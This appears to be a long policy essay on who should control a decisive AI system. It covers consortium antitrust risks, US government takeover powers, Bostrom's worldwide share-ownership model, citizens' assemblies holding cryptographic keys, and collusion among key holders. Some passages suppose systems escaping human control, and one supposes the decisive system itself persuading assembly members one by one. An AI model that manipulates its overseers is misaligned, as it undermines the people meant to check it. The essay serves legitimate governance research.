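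Antitrust law also protects people from the companies, which is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Madhavi Singh warns that Project Glasswing could become a front for an illegal cartel. Members can secure their products before their competitors see the model. The group included Google but not OpenAI or Meta, and CrowdStrike had access that smaller security firms lacked. The members also exchange technical information in private, which could lead them to align their conduct in other ways. Singh does not claim that they have done so, but she proposes a business review letter to limit what they share and how long their exclusive access lasts.

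Anthropic would presumably reply that attackers could use the same model if it were public. This is a strong reason for restricting access, but not for letting the company that sells the model choose who gets it. With a decisive system, the members' head start would be far larger than a few months of safer software, and competitors might never recover.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, similarly calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies shape rules that only they can afford to follow. Audits do cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one. But a rule that applied only to models near the frontier would exempt most small companies, and no small company is close to building a decisive system. The risk of capture is greater if the consortium sets the threshold, because it could lower the threshold whenever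 a new competitor came close.

### How the host government could take over

The US government could take control of a consortium that included the leading American developers without joining it. One way it can put pressure on them is through its purchasing. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and in March ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude assistant. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War on 28 February.

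Anthropic could refuse because it was willing to lose the business, but the government needed only one willing supplier. A consortium could leave the government without one if its members agreed on the same limits and refused together. However, this joint refusal to deal would be another possible breach of the Sherman Act. The government could use antitrust law against developers who resist it and offer an exemption to those who cooperate.

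Export controls are more powerful because they can stop a company from selling a product. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with them, according to Nolan. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. American export rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States as an export. A consortium with British or French members might therefore need Washington's permission to share its own weights with them.

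Emergency law gives the government its strongest powers over companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. Officials threatened to use it against Anthropic during the February dispute, according to press reports. The law does not clearly allow the government to seize a company. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress can authorize much more. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a 1916 act, and in 1946 Congress gave a new federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it.

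Such a takeover would put elected officials in charge, and they have a better claim to authority over Americans than company boards do. Forethought also sees the government's ability to seize a private project as a check on the company. But a takeover would replace several key holders with one. If four companies must all consent to an abuse, and each would independently approve it one time in ten, the chance of abuse is 0.0001. If one government can compel all four and would approve one time in ten, the chance is 0.1, unless courts or employees refuse to go along.

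Splitting the keys between companies in several countries would make it harder for one government to compel enough of them to use their keys. Suppose three American and two foreign companies each held one key, and four keys were needed. The United States could compel the three American companies but would still need a fourth key. Choosing companies under different governments would then matter as much as choosing companies with different owners. However, most of the leading developers outside China are American, and the United States could use its export controls to keep a foreign company from getting a key.

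## Control through worldwide share ownership

Frontier developers raise money by selling shares, and a share often carries a vote. If people and governments around the world owned voting shares in the company that built a decisive AI system, they would have some control over the system without a treaty. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) develops this idea as an alternative to a national project or a new international body. He means it mainly for the period before full superintelligence and calls it very imperfect.

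### How the model works

In the fullest version, one American company leads in AI development. It lists on a stock exchange and arranges the sale so that many people own shares from the start. All the shares earn profits, but some carry more votes than others. Bostrom's illustrative figures are 1 vote for a Class A share, 10 for Class B and 1,000 for Class C. Anyone in the world might buy Class A shares. The company might reserve Classes B and C for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give some Class C shares to its founders. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could also buy shares, up to a limit such as 20% per country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would own a significant portion.

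The US government would help the company pull ahead by subsidizing it, limiting competitors' access to chips, and waiving antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several should lead, and the version with several companies does not include this help.

The US government could still regulate the company, block a product, or halt development until the company met safety standards. But it would promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its promise.

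Shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, but directors and executives run the business and would decide how to use the system. This allows fairly fast decisions. Bostrom expects regulation to lag far behind an intelligence explosion and compares the company's leaders to field commanders, who must act on their own judgement. To keep some oversight, he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or government representatives inside the company.

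### One vote, worked through

Suppose the company has a billion shares, with 899 million in Class A, 100 million in Class B and 1 million in Class C. The founders own all of Class C. China has not accepted the framework, so its state fund can buy only Class A.

| Holder | Class A (millions) | Class B (millions) | Class C (millions) | Share of company | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 34.5% |
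| American investors | 400 | 50 | 0 | 45.0% | 31.0% |
| Allied investors and governments | 249 | 50 | 0 | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Chinese state fund | 200 | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | 6.9% |
| Small investors elsewhere | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 1.7% |

If directors are elected by simple majority, any two of the first three groups can elect them. The Chinese fund and the small investors cannot change the result, even together, because no single large group comes within 8.6 points of a majority. China would therefore be an excluded state despite owning a fifth of the company.

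If a charter change needs two thirds of the votes, the founders can block it alone with a thousandth of the equity, because everyone else together has only 65.5% of the votes. China's votes now matter a little, since the founders and the allied group could outvote the Americans with China's help. If the founders owned 2 million Class C shares instead of 1 million, they would have 51% of the votes and could elect the directors by themselves.

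A 20% cap on ownership is also a poor limit on voting power. If China accepted the framework and its 200 million shares included all 100 million Class B shares, it would have 38% of the votes, more than the founders. An effective cap would have to apply to votes as well as shares.

### Is it fairer than a national project?

Bostrom defends the model as fairer than a project owned by one country, using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. To calculate it, economists plot the share of the total owned by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. The coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under this curve. It is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything.

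In a purely American project, 95.8% of the world's people would own nothing, and the other 4.2% are assumed to own equal shares. The Lorenz curve therefore stays at zero until the last 4.2% and then rises in a straight line. The area under it is half of 0.042, and the Gini coefficient is one minus twice that area, or about 0.96. World wealth has a coefficient of about 0.89. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth. He adds that the gap between share ownership and the American project would widen once governments taxed the profits and spent the money on their citizens.

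The estimate for shares is a reasonable rough measure of who would get the profits, but the comparison depends heavily on the choice of a US project. When one group shares equally and everyone else has nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of the world's population. A Chinese national project would score about 0.83 and a joint US-Chinese project about 0.79, both more equal than world share ownership. MacAskill's nine founding countries would score about 0.91, roughly the same as share ownership. Few people would conclude that a project run by the Chinese Communist Party gives ordinary people more control than a listed company. The formula assumes all citizens have an equal say, which Bostrom himself calls optimistic for the United States.

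The coefficient is a worse guide to control, because votes are not proportional to economic ownership. If a handful of founders have half the votes and the rest are distributed as unequally as shares, the coefficient for votes rises from about 0.91 to between 0.95 and 0.96, and the advantage over the American project almost disappears. Even this understates the problem, since someone with a reliable majority has all the power. The coefficient for voting power, as measured by the Shapley-Shubik index, would be practically 1.

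Most small investors would not vote their shares. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares this delegation to representative democracy. But savers usually choose a fund for its fees and returns, and moving their savings elsewhere is a very weak substitute for voting out a government.

### Founders, the poor and the host government

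Some critics object to rewarding the founders at all. One, who turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, argues that the model would legitimise enormous gains for people who made the world less safe. Bostrom replies that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, but that governments could add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. Taxes would reduce the founders' wealth but not their voting rights. On votes, he says only that both profits and voting rights should ideally be widely distributed, and the model does not require this.

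Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under the realistic alternatives, such as an American national project or a privately held company. Their governments, charities or religious organisations could also buy shares for them and decide democratically how to vote. This would be expensive. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each when it went public in November 2026, so one share for each of India's 1.46 billion people would have cost about $121 billion, roughly 3% of the country's annual output. India would then have had about a tenth of the votes, while the founders have a majority.

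The host government might also seize the company. Bostrom hopes that wealthy and influential people would resist this if they owned shares. As a further safeguard, foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to the data centres, which would run only while enough of those governments kept sending signed messages. If nine governments held keys and at least four had to send messages, at least six would have to stop sending them to shut the centres down.

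A later version of his paper argues that American property law is also more dependable than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a new law, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, including foreigners' property. One of his examples is the 1868 treaty that guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. The United States took the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back.

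That award was compensation under the Fifth Amendment, so the case also shows the weakness of relying on property law, which protects the value of what people own but may not return the thing itself. Shareholders in a seized AI company might get a fair price and still lose all say over the system. Bostrom's reply to a critic who thought that President Trump had made American guarantees worthless has a similar weakness. He pointed out that the interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was not high by historical standards, so investors still trusted the country's basic financial commitments. But trusting the US to repay its debts is different from trusting it to let foreigners help control a weapon.

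The courts sometimes protect a company's independence. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Department of War had retaliated unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But the ruling came about six months after the dispute began, longer than the usual gap between the leading developers. US law also lets officials block foreign investments, cap them or remove their voting rights on national security grounds, so the government could exclude China from control without nationalising any company.

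### Would it stop a dangerous system?

Share ownership does not prevent anyone from building a system that escapes human control. Bostrom says that all the governance models he compares have this problem, but that under his, both the company and the host government must agree to a step, while in a government project only the government must. The company's veto adds little if both make the same mistake, which they may, since both would want to stay ahead of China.

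A member of MIRI's technical governance team disputed that every model shares the problem, arguing that the halt the team proposes would deal with the danger directly. The member added that such a plan would give a veto to at least every country with nuclear weapons, or something similar.

Bostrom is right only about the models he compared, all of which are ways to build AGI. He says his paper does not address whether anyone should build it, and he thinks developers are more likely to align AI than governments are to shut it down. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how likely alignment and a shutdown are. If an enforceable halt is feasible, a company that attracts investors from every country could make it harder to achieve, because millions of people would lose money. If it is not, the version with a single company could give that company enough of a lead to slow down and test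 its safeguards. The version with several competing companies lacks this advantage and is much closer to the present situation.

### Why Bostrom prefers it to the alternatives

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership is feasible as well as fair. A national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need enormous public funding, and AI companies would resist it. An international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would be slow to set up and would struggle to prevent espionage if it recruited worldwide. Private investors can fund a listed company immediately under existing laws.

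He sees Intelsat as closer to his model, because its members invested money and received a return. The main difference is that individuals and companies can own shares in his version, which he thinks would give influential people a reason to defend the project. He concedes that other governments might prefer a treaty organisation, partly because it would seem more legitimate and partly because the United States would collect most of the taxes on an American company's profits. Rivals would also keep building their own systems, though perhaps with less urgency if they owned part of the leading project.

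### Who owns the developers in late 2026

When he wrote the paper in June 2025, Bostrom thought existing ownership already roughly resembled his model. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were listed companies, although their founders held most of the votes. Since then, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have also gone public.

Anthropic made the largest stock market debut on record on 19 November 2026, according to Chong, in *‘IPO and beyond’*. It raised about $81.3 billion and was worth around $1.5 trillion at the offer price. It is also a public benefit corporation, as Bostrom's company could be. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, which separate profit from control much more completely than his three do:

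| Class | Holder | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

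The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, which give each of them 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express. Together they therefore have about 61%. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast the Class F vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote is split in the same proportions as the public's votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class F share lapses if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. Until then, the founders keep control even if they give away nearly all their other shares. The main limit on their control is the trust's power over the board, and public shareholders have no part in that power.

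Large investors get no votes either. After the listing, Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, all in Class N, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The company's Public Benefit Fund, which resembles the charitable owners Bostrom wants, has about 5%, also in Class N. Few investors seem to mind. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes also did better on average in their first three years than those with one. Investors who expect high returns have little reason to demand votes, so the market is unlikely to spread control by itself.

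Foreign states have invested in Anthropic, but on a much smaller scale than Bostrom's 20%. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, put in more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1% before the listing, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, MGX, also made large gains from the listing, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The prospectus does not name most holders with less than 5%, so outsiders can't calculate foreign governments' total stake.

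OpenAI is further from worldwide share ownership because its shares are not open to everyone. Microsoft received about 27% in the 2025 restructuring, slightly more than the foundation, and employees and other investors held the rest. MGX had already invested in 2024. According to AllMind, OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead. A listing would let people around the world share in its profits, but the foundation would still choose the directors unless OpenAI also changed its charter.

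## Citizens as key holders

Bostrom's model gives votes to people who can afford shares. Citizens could also hold keys without buying them, on the ground that a decisive system would have power over everyone. They could vote directly in a referendum, or elect delegates to hold the keys for them. An assembly chosen by lot could decide for everyone. Or a public process could write the model specification and leave the use of the system to others. Opinion polls can't replace any of these because, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, they give only broad indications of how people may judge a proposal.

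### Referendums and elected delegates

A referendum puts a question to every voter, which gives it the strongest claim to democratic authority. Switzerland holds national votes up to four times a year, and a change to its constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A worldwide referendum could require a similar double majority of voters and countries.

Whoever writes a referendum question has a good deal of influence over the result. Before Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, the government planned a yes-or-no question on whether the country should remain a member. The Electoral Commission advised that this wording might favour remaining, and the government changed it. A fair question about a decisive AI system would be much harder to write, since most voters would know little about what the system could do.

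Referendums are also slow. India took six weeks to collect 642 million votes in its 2024 general election, and the world has about nine times that many adults. And no one can keep a plan secret while asking the whole world to approve it. Referendums are therefore useless for approving particular tasks, but they would suit rare decisions that can wait, such as accepting the roster or making part of the model specification permanent.

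Elected delegates could act much faster. The nearest existing model is the European Parliament, which has 720 members from 27 countries, with specialist committees and staff. Malta has six seats and Germany has 96, a compromise between representing states equally and representing people equally. Voters can remove these members, and delegates who held keys could be vetted and trusted with secrets like other senior officials. But only about half of eligible voters took part in the 2024 election, and voters in European elections tend to focus on national politics, so a worldwide election might reveal little about what people want from an AI system.

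Delegates also form parties, which tend to vote as blocs. The delegates are publicly known, so outsiders know whom to bribe. In December 2022 Belgian police seized about €1.5 million in cash while investigating whether Qatar and Morocco had bribed members of the European Parliament. Both governments deny it.

### How an assembly chosen by lot works

Members of an assembly chosen by lot don't have to fund a campaign or follow a party. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) ran such an assembly on AI in November 2025, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

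The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age and sex, and the organisers sent each person a questionnaire and an invitation to take part. Of the 734 who answered, 177 (2.5% of those invited) said they were interested and free for all four days.

The organisers then drew 40 of the volunteers in a stratified lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted the odds to bring the group as close as possible to those targets. This mattered because about 49% of volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered, and 6.8% placed themselves on the political right, compared with 11.2%. In the final group the shares were 37.5% and 8.1%.

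The briefing took up the first day and the second morning. A professor from the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works, two members of the national parliament discussed regulation, and other experts answered questions. Members then deliberated in small groups and had identified eight clusters of issues by the end of the first weekend. Two weeks later they reduced these to five and drafted proposals for each. On the last day they edited the wording together on a large screen and settled disagreements by vote.

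The assembly's members finished with 20 proposals, including a new federal office for AI and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Their opening message also asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. If such an assembly held a key, it would finish by voting on whether to use it.

### How large a panel must be

A random panel can miss small groups entirely. If a group makes up a share s of the population, the chance that a panel of n people includes none of its members is (1 − s)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a group that is 1% of the population. Its last column gives the chance that a view held by 40% of the population has a majority on the panel.

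| Panel size | No one from a 1% group | A 40% minority has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | practically zero |

Germany has about 1% of the world's people, so more than a third of 100-person panels drawn at random from the world's population would include nobody from Germany. Even with 1,000 people per panel, only about one panel in 800 would include anyone from Tuvalu. A panel needs 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

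These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to accept the invitation. If members of the 1% group accept half as often as others, the chance that a panel of 100 has none of them rises from 37% to 61%. Organisers can reserve a seat for any group they think of, but a panel of 100 cannot include every small language, religion and region. One member in a hundred also has almost no voting power, though they may tell the others something they did not know.

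The last column is more relevant to abuse. One time in five, a panel of 15, the size of the Security Council, would give a majority to a view that most people reject. A panel of 100 would rarely do so.

### Public input at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

A public process for writing the model specification would give citizens the power to change the system, and that power can override the other two. AI companies have tried versions of this process with chatbots since 2023.

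Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the exercise that Obsolete criticised. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The 1,002 US adults who took part in 2023 used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests they thought a constitution could not carry out, which left 275 statements.

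Each statement's rank depended on a score, calculated by multiplying together the share of each opinion group that agreed with it, so that no group could be outvoted. An algorithm found two such groups among the voters. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement, about 86% of all voters agree, but the score is only 0.60. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. The method doesn't protect a minority too small to form its own opinion group, such as a 1% minority with about ten members in a sample of this size.

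Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well at language and mathematics. The organisers still made many choices. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and kept only as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained.

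OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of the winning teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, and some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team's guidelines for American users, including on vaccines, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The team always met a small group who thought it was wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, and majority voting overruled them.

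Meta, which owns Facebook, held larger events. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in October 2023 when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, such as whether users may have romantic relationships with them. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys but did not join the discussions. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by between four and nine percentage points. A second forum in 2024 had 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's list of its forums.

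OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's specification. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to the specification to adopt, postpone or reject. They were least likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules, which would matter most in a decisive system.

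### Assemblies on AI in 2025 and 2026

National events since then have mostly dealt with ordinary regulation. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the provisions of Colorado's AI law. A month later 503 people in India and the United States met in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* to consider how to use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash also took part.

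In spring 2026, a one-day event in Edinburgh gathered 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the public. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the participants asked for a legal test of public benefit before companies may use Scottish health data. Many attended because of their jobs, so this was a meeting of interested parties, not an assembly chosen by lot.

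In autumn 2026, the European Commission convened a panel closer to the Swiss model. About 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states met three times in three months and made 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI as one topic among many, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

A worldwide assembly on AI is still a proposal. In 2023 Fortune published an argument for a global assembly on AI alongside local ones, and by 2026 a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI was asking the United Nations to include one in its Global Dialogue. Davies warned in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a paper for the July meeting, that AI governance without public participation would lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. The closest working example was an assembly on climate and food, whose 105 members met online for 14 three-hour sessions between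 17 January and 14 March 2026 (*Climate and food from a global perspective*).

### Did anyone have to obey?

None of these organisers describes the outcome as binding on a developer or a government. Meta says its forums inform its decisions, and the European Commission says the same of its panel. The Swiss organisers call their proposals a basis for further reflection. In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily added one principle from its exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

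Governments can bind themselves more firmly. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia promised that if an assembly of 160 randomly chosen citizens recommended a new voting system, the recommendation would go straight to a referendum. The assembly did recommend one, and 57.7% of voters approved it in 2005, but the old system stayed because the government had required 60%. The assembly therefore chose the proposal put to voters, while politicians decided how much support it needed to pass.

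A promise to follow a citizens' assembly's decisions could be built into a decisive AI system. The system could refuse certain tasks until a majority of panel members had signed with cryptographic keys, as chips would in Aarne and Petrie's design. The assembly would then hold keys instead of only advising, either alone or as a chamber beside states.

### Why a panel's authority is disputed

Legitimacy is the best argument for a citizens' panel. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, thinks that including the public could remedy Americans' lack of trust in the institutions that govern AI. A panel also passes the all-affected test better than any club of states, if everyone has the same chance of selection. Because its members return to ordinary life afterwards, they would live under whatever they had approved.

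In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that such a panel requires everyone else to defer blindly to strangers. Voters can remove a politician who betrays them, but they cannot vote out a panel. A panel also stops being representative as its members learn things the public has not learned and change their opinions. The Swiss members and Meta's participants both became more favourable to AI.

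Defenders answer that people accept trial juries on the same terms. That argument works for a verdict on one defendant, but a decision about a decisive system could affect billions of people who have heard none of the evidence. A panel would have a better claim to authority if it could only veto the system's actions or decide when to call a referendum than if it could order the system to act.

### Secrecy, speed and technical knowledge

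Larger panels also make secrets harder to keep. If 1% of people would leak or sell a secret, the sampling formula gives a 14% chance that a panel of 15 includes at least one of them, 63% for a panel of 100, and more than 99.99% for a panel of 1,000. A panel large enough to be almost certain to include someone from a 1% minority is therefore equally likely to include a leaker. Vetting would lower the risk, but the vetting agency could then exclude people for their opinions.

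American federal grand juries suggest that a small panel of citizens can make decisions based on secret information. Between 16 and 23 citizens hear evidence in private, and at least 12 must agree before a prosecutor can bring serious charges. But their secrets are much less valuable than a plan to disable another country's missiles.

Assemblies have also been too slow for a crisis. The Swiss one needed two weekends after months of preparation, and the climate assembly spread 42 hours of meetings over eight weeks. A standing panel could be faster. Its members might train for a few weeks, stay on call for three months, and then hand over to others. But they would be easier to bribe, threaten or lobby, because people could identify them in advance.

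Citizens' lack of technical knowledge matters less for some decisions than for others. In Switzerland, 53% of respondents to the questionnaire said they knew little or nothing about AI. Citizens can still judge whether anyone should use a system to disarm another country, because this depends mainly on values, but they are badly placed to judge whether a test proves that a new version is safe. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* for looking closely at which questions suit an assembly. Even a question of values would often depend on a prediction, such as how many people a cyberattack would kill, and members would have to get that prediction from experts who might work for the developer.

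### Steering a panel through its briefing

Whoever chooses a panel's experts and agenda can influence its conclusions without interfering with its votes. In Switzerland the host, EPFL, supplied the main lecturer, and one of the panel's final proposals asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing EPFL as an example. Members may well have wanted this anyway, since universities were the most trusted institutions in the survey taken beforehand. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average, but this is weak evidence of neutrality, since people who had been skilfully steered might give the same rating.

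Meta's forum had better protections. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material, participants heard arguments for and against every proposal, and competing experts answered their questions. But Meta chose the four countries, and the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, so participants could not decide whether the company should offer them. The control group helps show that the event changed people's minds, but it can't show whether participants were better informed or merely nudged.

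One remedy is to let opponents write half of the briefing and choose half of the experts, as the two sides do in a trial. Grand juries, which usually hear only the prosecutor's case, almost always approve the charges. Organisers could also run two panels at once, each briefed by a different team. If the panels reached opposite conclusions, the briefings would be the likely reason, and neither result should be used to turn a key.

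### Persuasion by AI systems

A rival government or company, or the decisive system itself, might try to persuade members one by one. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute published evidence that AI would be very good at this. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

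In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had researched them for about eight hours and could win bonuses. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to humans.

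Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted systems had answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers think AI persuades mainly by fitting in more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when restricted. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

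Participants could also give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised nearly 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had disappeared.

The fading does little to protect a panel, because members vote soon after hearing the arguments. Imagine 100 members, of whom 40 favour handing control of the system to one country and 60 oppose it. If an AI system talked to every opponent and converted 48% of them, 69 members would be in favour, enough for a two-thirds majority. Human persuaders with the same access would bring the number in favour to between 54 and 60.

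This is close to a worst case, because the participants were volunteers who each talked alone to one persuader about ordinary British policies, with nobody to argue the other side. Members of an assembly discuss what they hear, and they might care more about getting the decision right. Nobody has tested how much this would protect them from persuasion.

The experiments help in choosing protections. Labelling messages as AI-written probably wouldn't protect members, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that labels have not been found to weaken the messages' effect. Members could do without AI systems, as the Swiss assembly did, or limit them to human speed and message length. Independent fact-checkers should review the claims, because members can't reliably catch the false ones themselves. A delay before the vote would let some of the pressure wear off, but members would also forget some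 of what the honest experts had taught them. Isolating members would keep outsiders away, but it would leave the organisers as their only source of information.

None of these measures deals with a supplier that controls the AI the members consult. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. A panel overseeing a decisive system should therefore get its advice from people and systems that the developer does not control.

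### People who cannot choose freely

About two fifths of the world's people live in countries that Freedom House, an American research organisation, rates as not free. If the governments of those countries picked the delegates, the delegates would represent the governments, which would already hold keys under many of the other arrangements.

Outsiders could run the lottery. Meta's 2024 forum on chatbots included people in Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, so organisers can recruit there on that subject. Voting on whether to disarm their own government would be more dangerous for members. The state could imprison those it identified, threaten their families or plant its own people among the volunteers. Secret ballots and hidden identities would help the members but would also make it harder for anyone else to check that the lottery was honest.

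Emigrants might speak for those who stayed behind. Tibetans in exile have elected a parliament since 1960, though the exiles are a small fraction of all Tibetans. In May 2024 Belarusian opposition groups held an online election for a council in exile, after the authorities had opened criminal cases against the candidates. Fewer than 7,000 people voted, from a country of about nine million. People who leave also often have different politics from those who stay, and they nearly always have different things at stake.

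The seats could instead stay empty until people can fill them freely. Suppose an assembly has 1,000 seats, allocated by population, and 400 are vacant. If a decision needs two thirds of all seats, or 667 votes, the 600 members present could not pass anything. If it needs two thirds of those present, 400 votes are enough, and delegates for two fifths of humanity can decide for the rest. Trustees could fill the empty seats, perhaps with only the power to refuse actions that would harm the people they represent. They would need to be independent of both the government those people live under and the governments that run the system, so, as with trustees for future people, it isn't clear who could appoint them.

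## How key holders could combine against everyone else

A group of key holders large enough to meet the threshold could turn the system on the remaining holders, or all the holders could turn it on people who have no key. Members of an ordinary organisation rarely turn on each other this way, because they will need each other's votes and money again next year. A decisive AI system weakens this restraint, because a group that met the threshold once might remove the other holders for good, leaving nobody to punish it.

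### A game that may end after one move

Game theorists explain cooperation in ordinary clubs with repeated games. Suppose a club pays each member 1 a year as long as everyone cooperates. A member who cheats gets 3 at once, but nobody gets anything afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a member puts on next year's payment relative to this year's. Cooperating forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 when δ is at least 2/3, so patient members keep to the rules. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play such games in a laboratory and found that they cheated significantly less when further rounds were possible.

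Suppose n holders of a decisive system divide a yearly benefit of 1 equally. Any k of them can try to remove the rest. They succeed with probability s, and each then receives 1/k every year from then on. If they fail, they lose everything.

Value of cooperating = (1/n) ÷ (1 − δ)

Value of joining the plot = s × (1/k) ÷ (1 − δ)

Both lines contain the factor 1/(1 − δ), so it cancels out and patience no longer protects the group. Cooperation is stable only if s is at most k/n.

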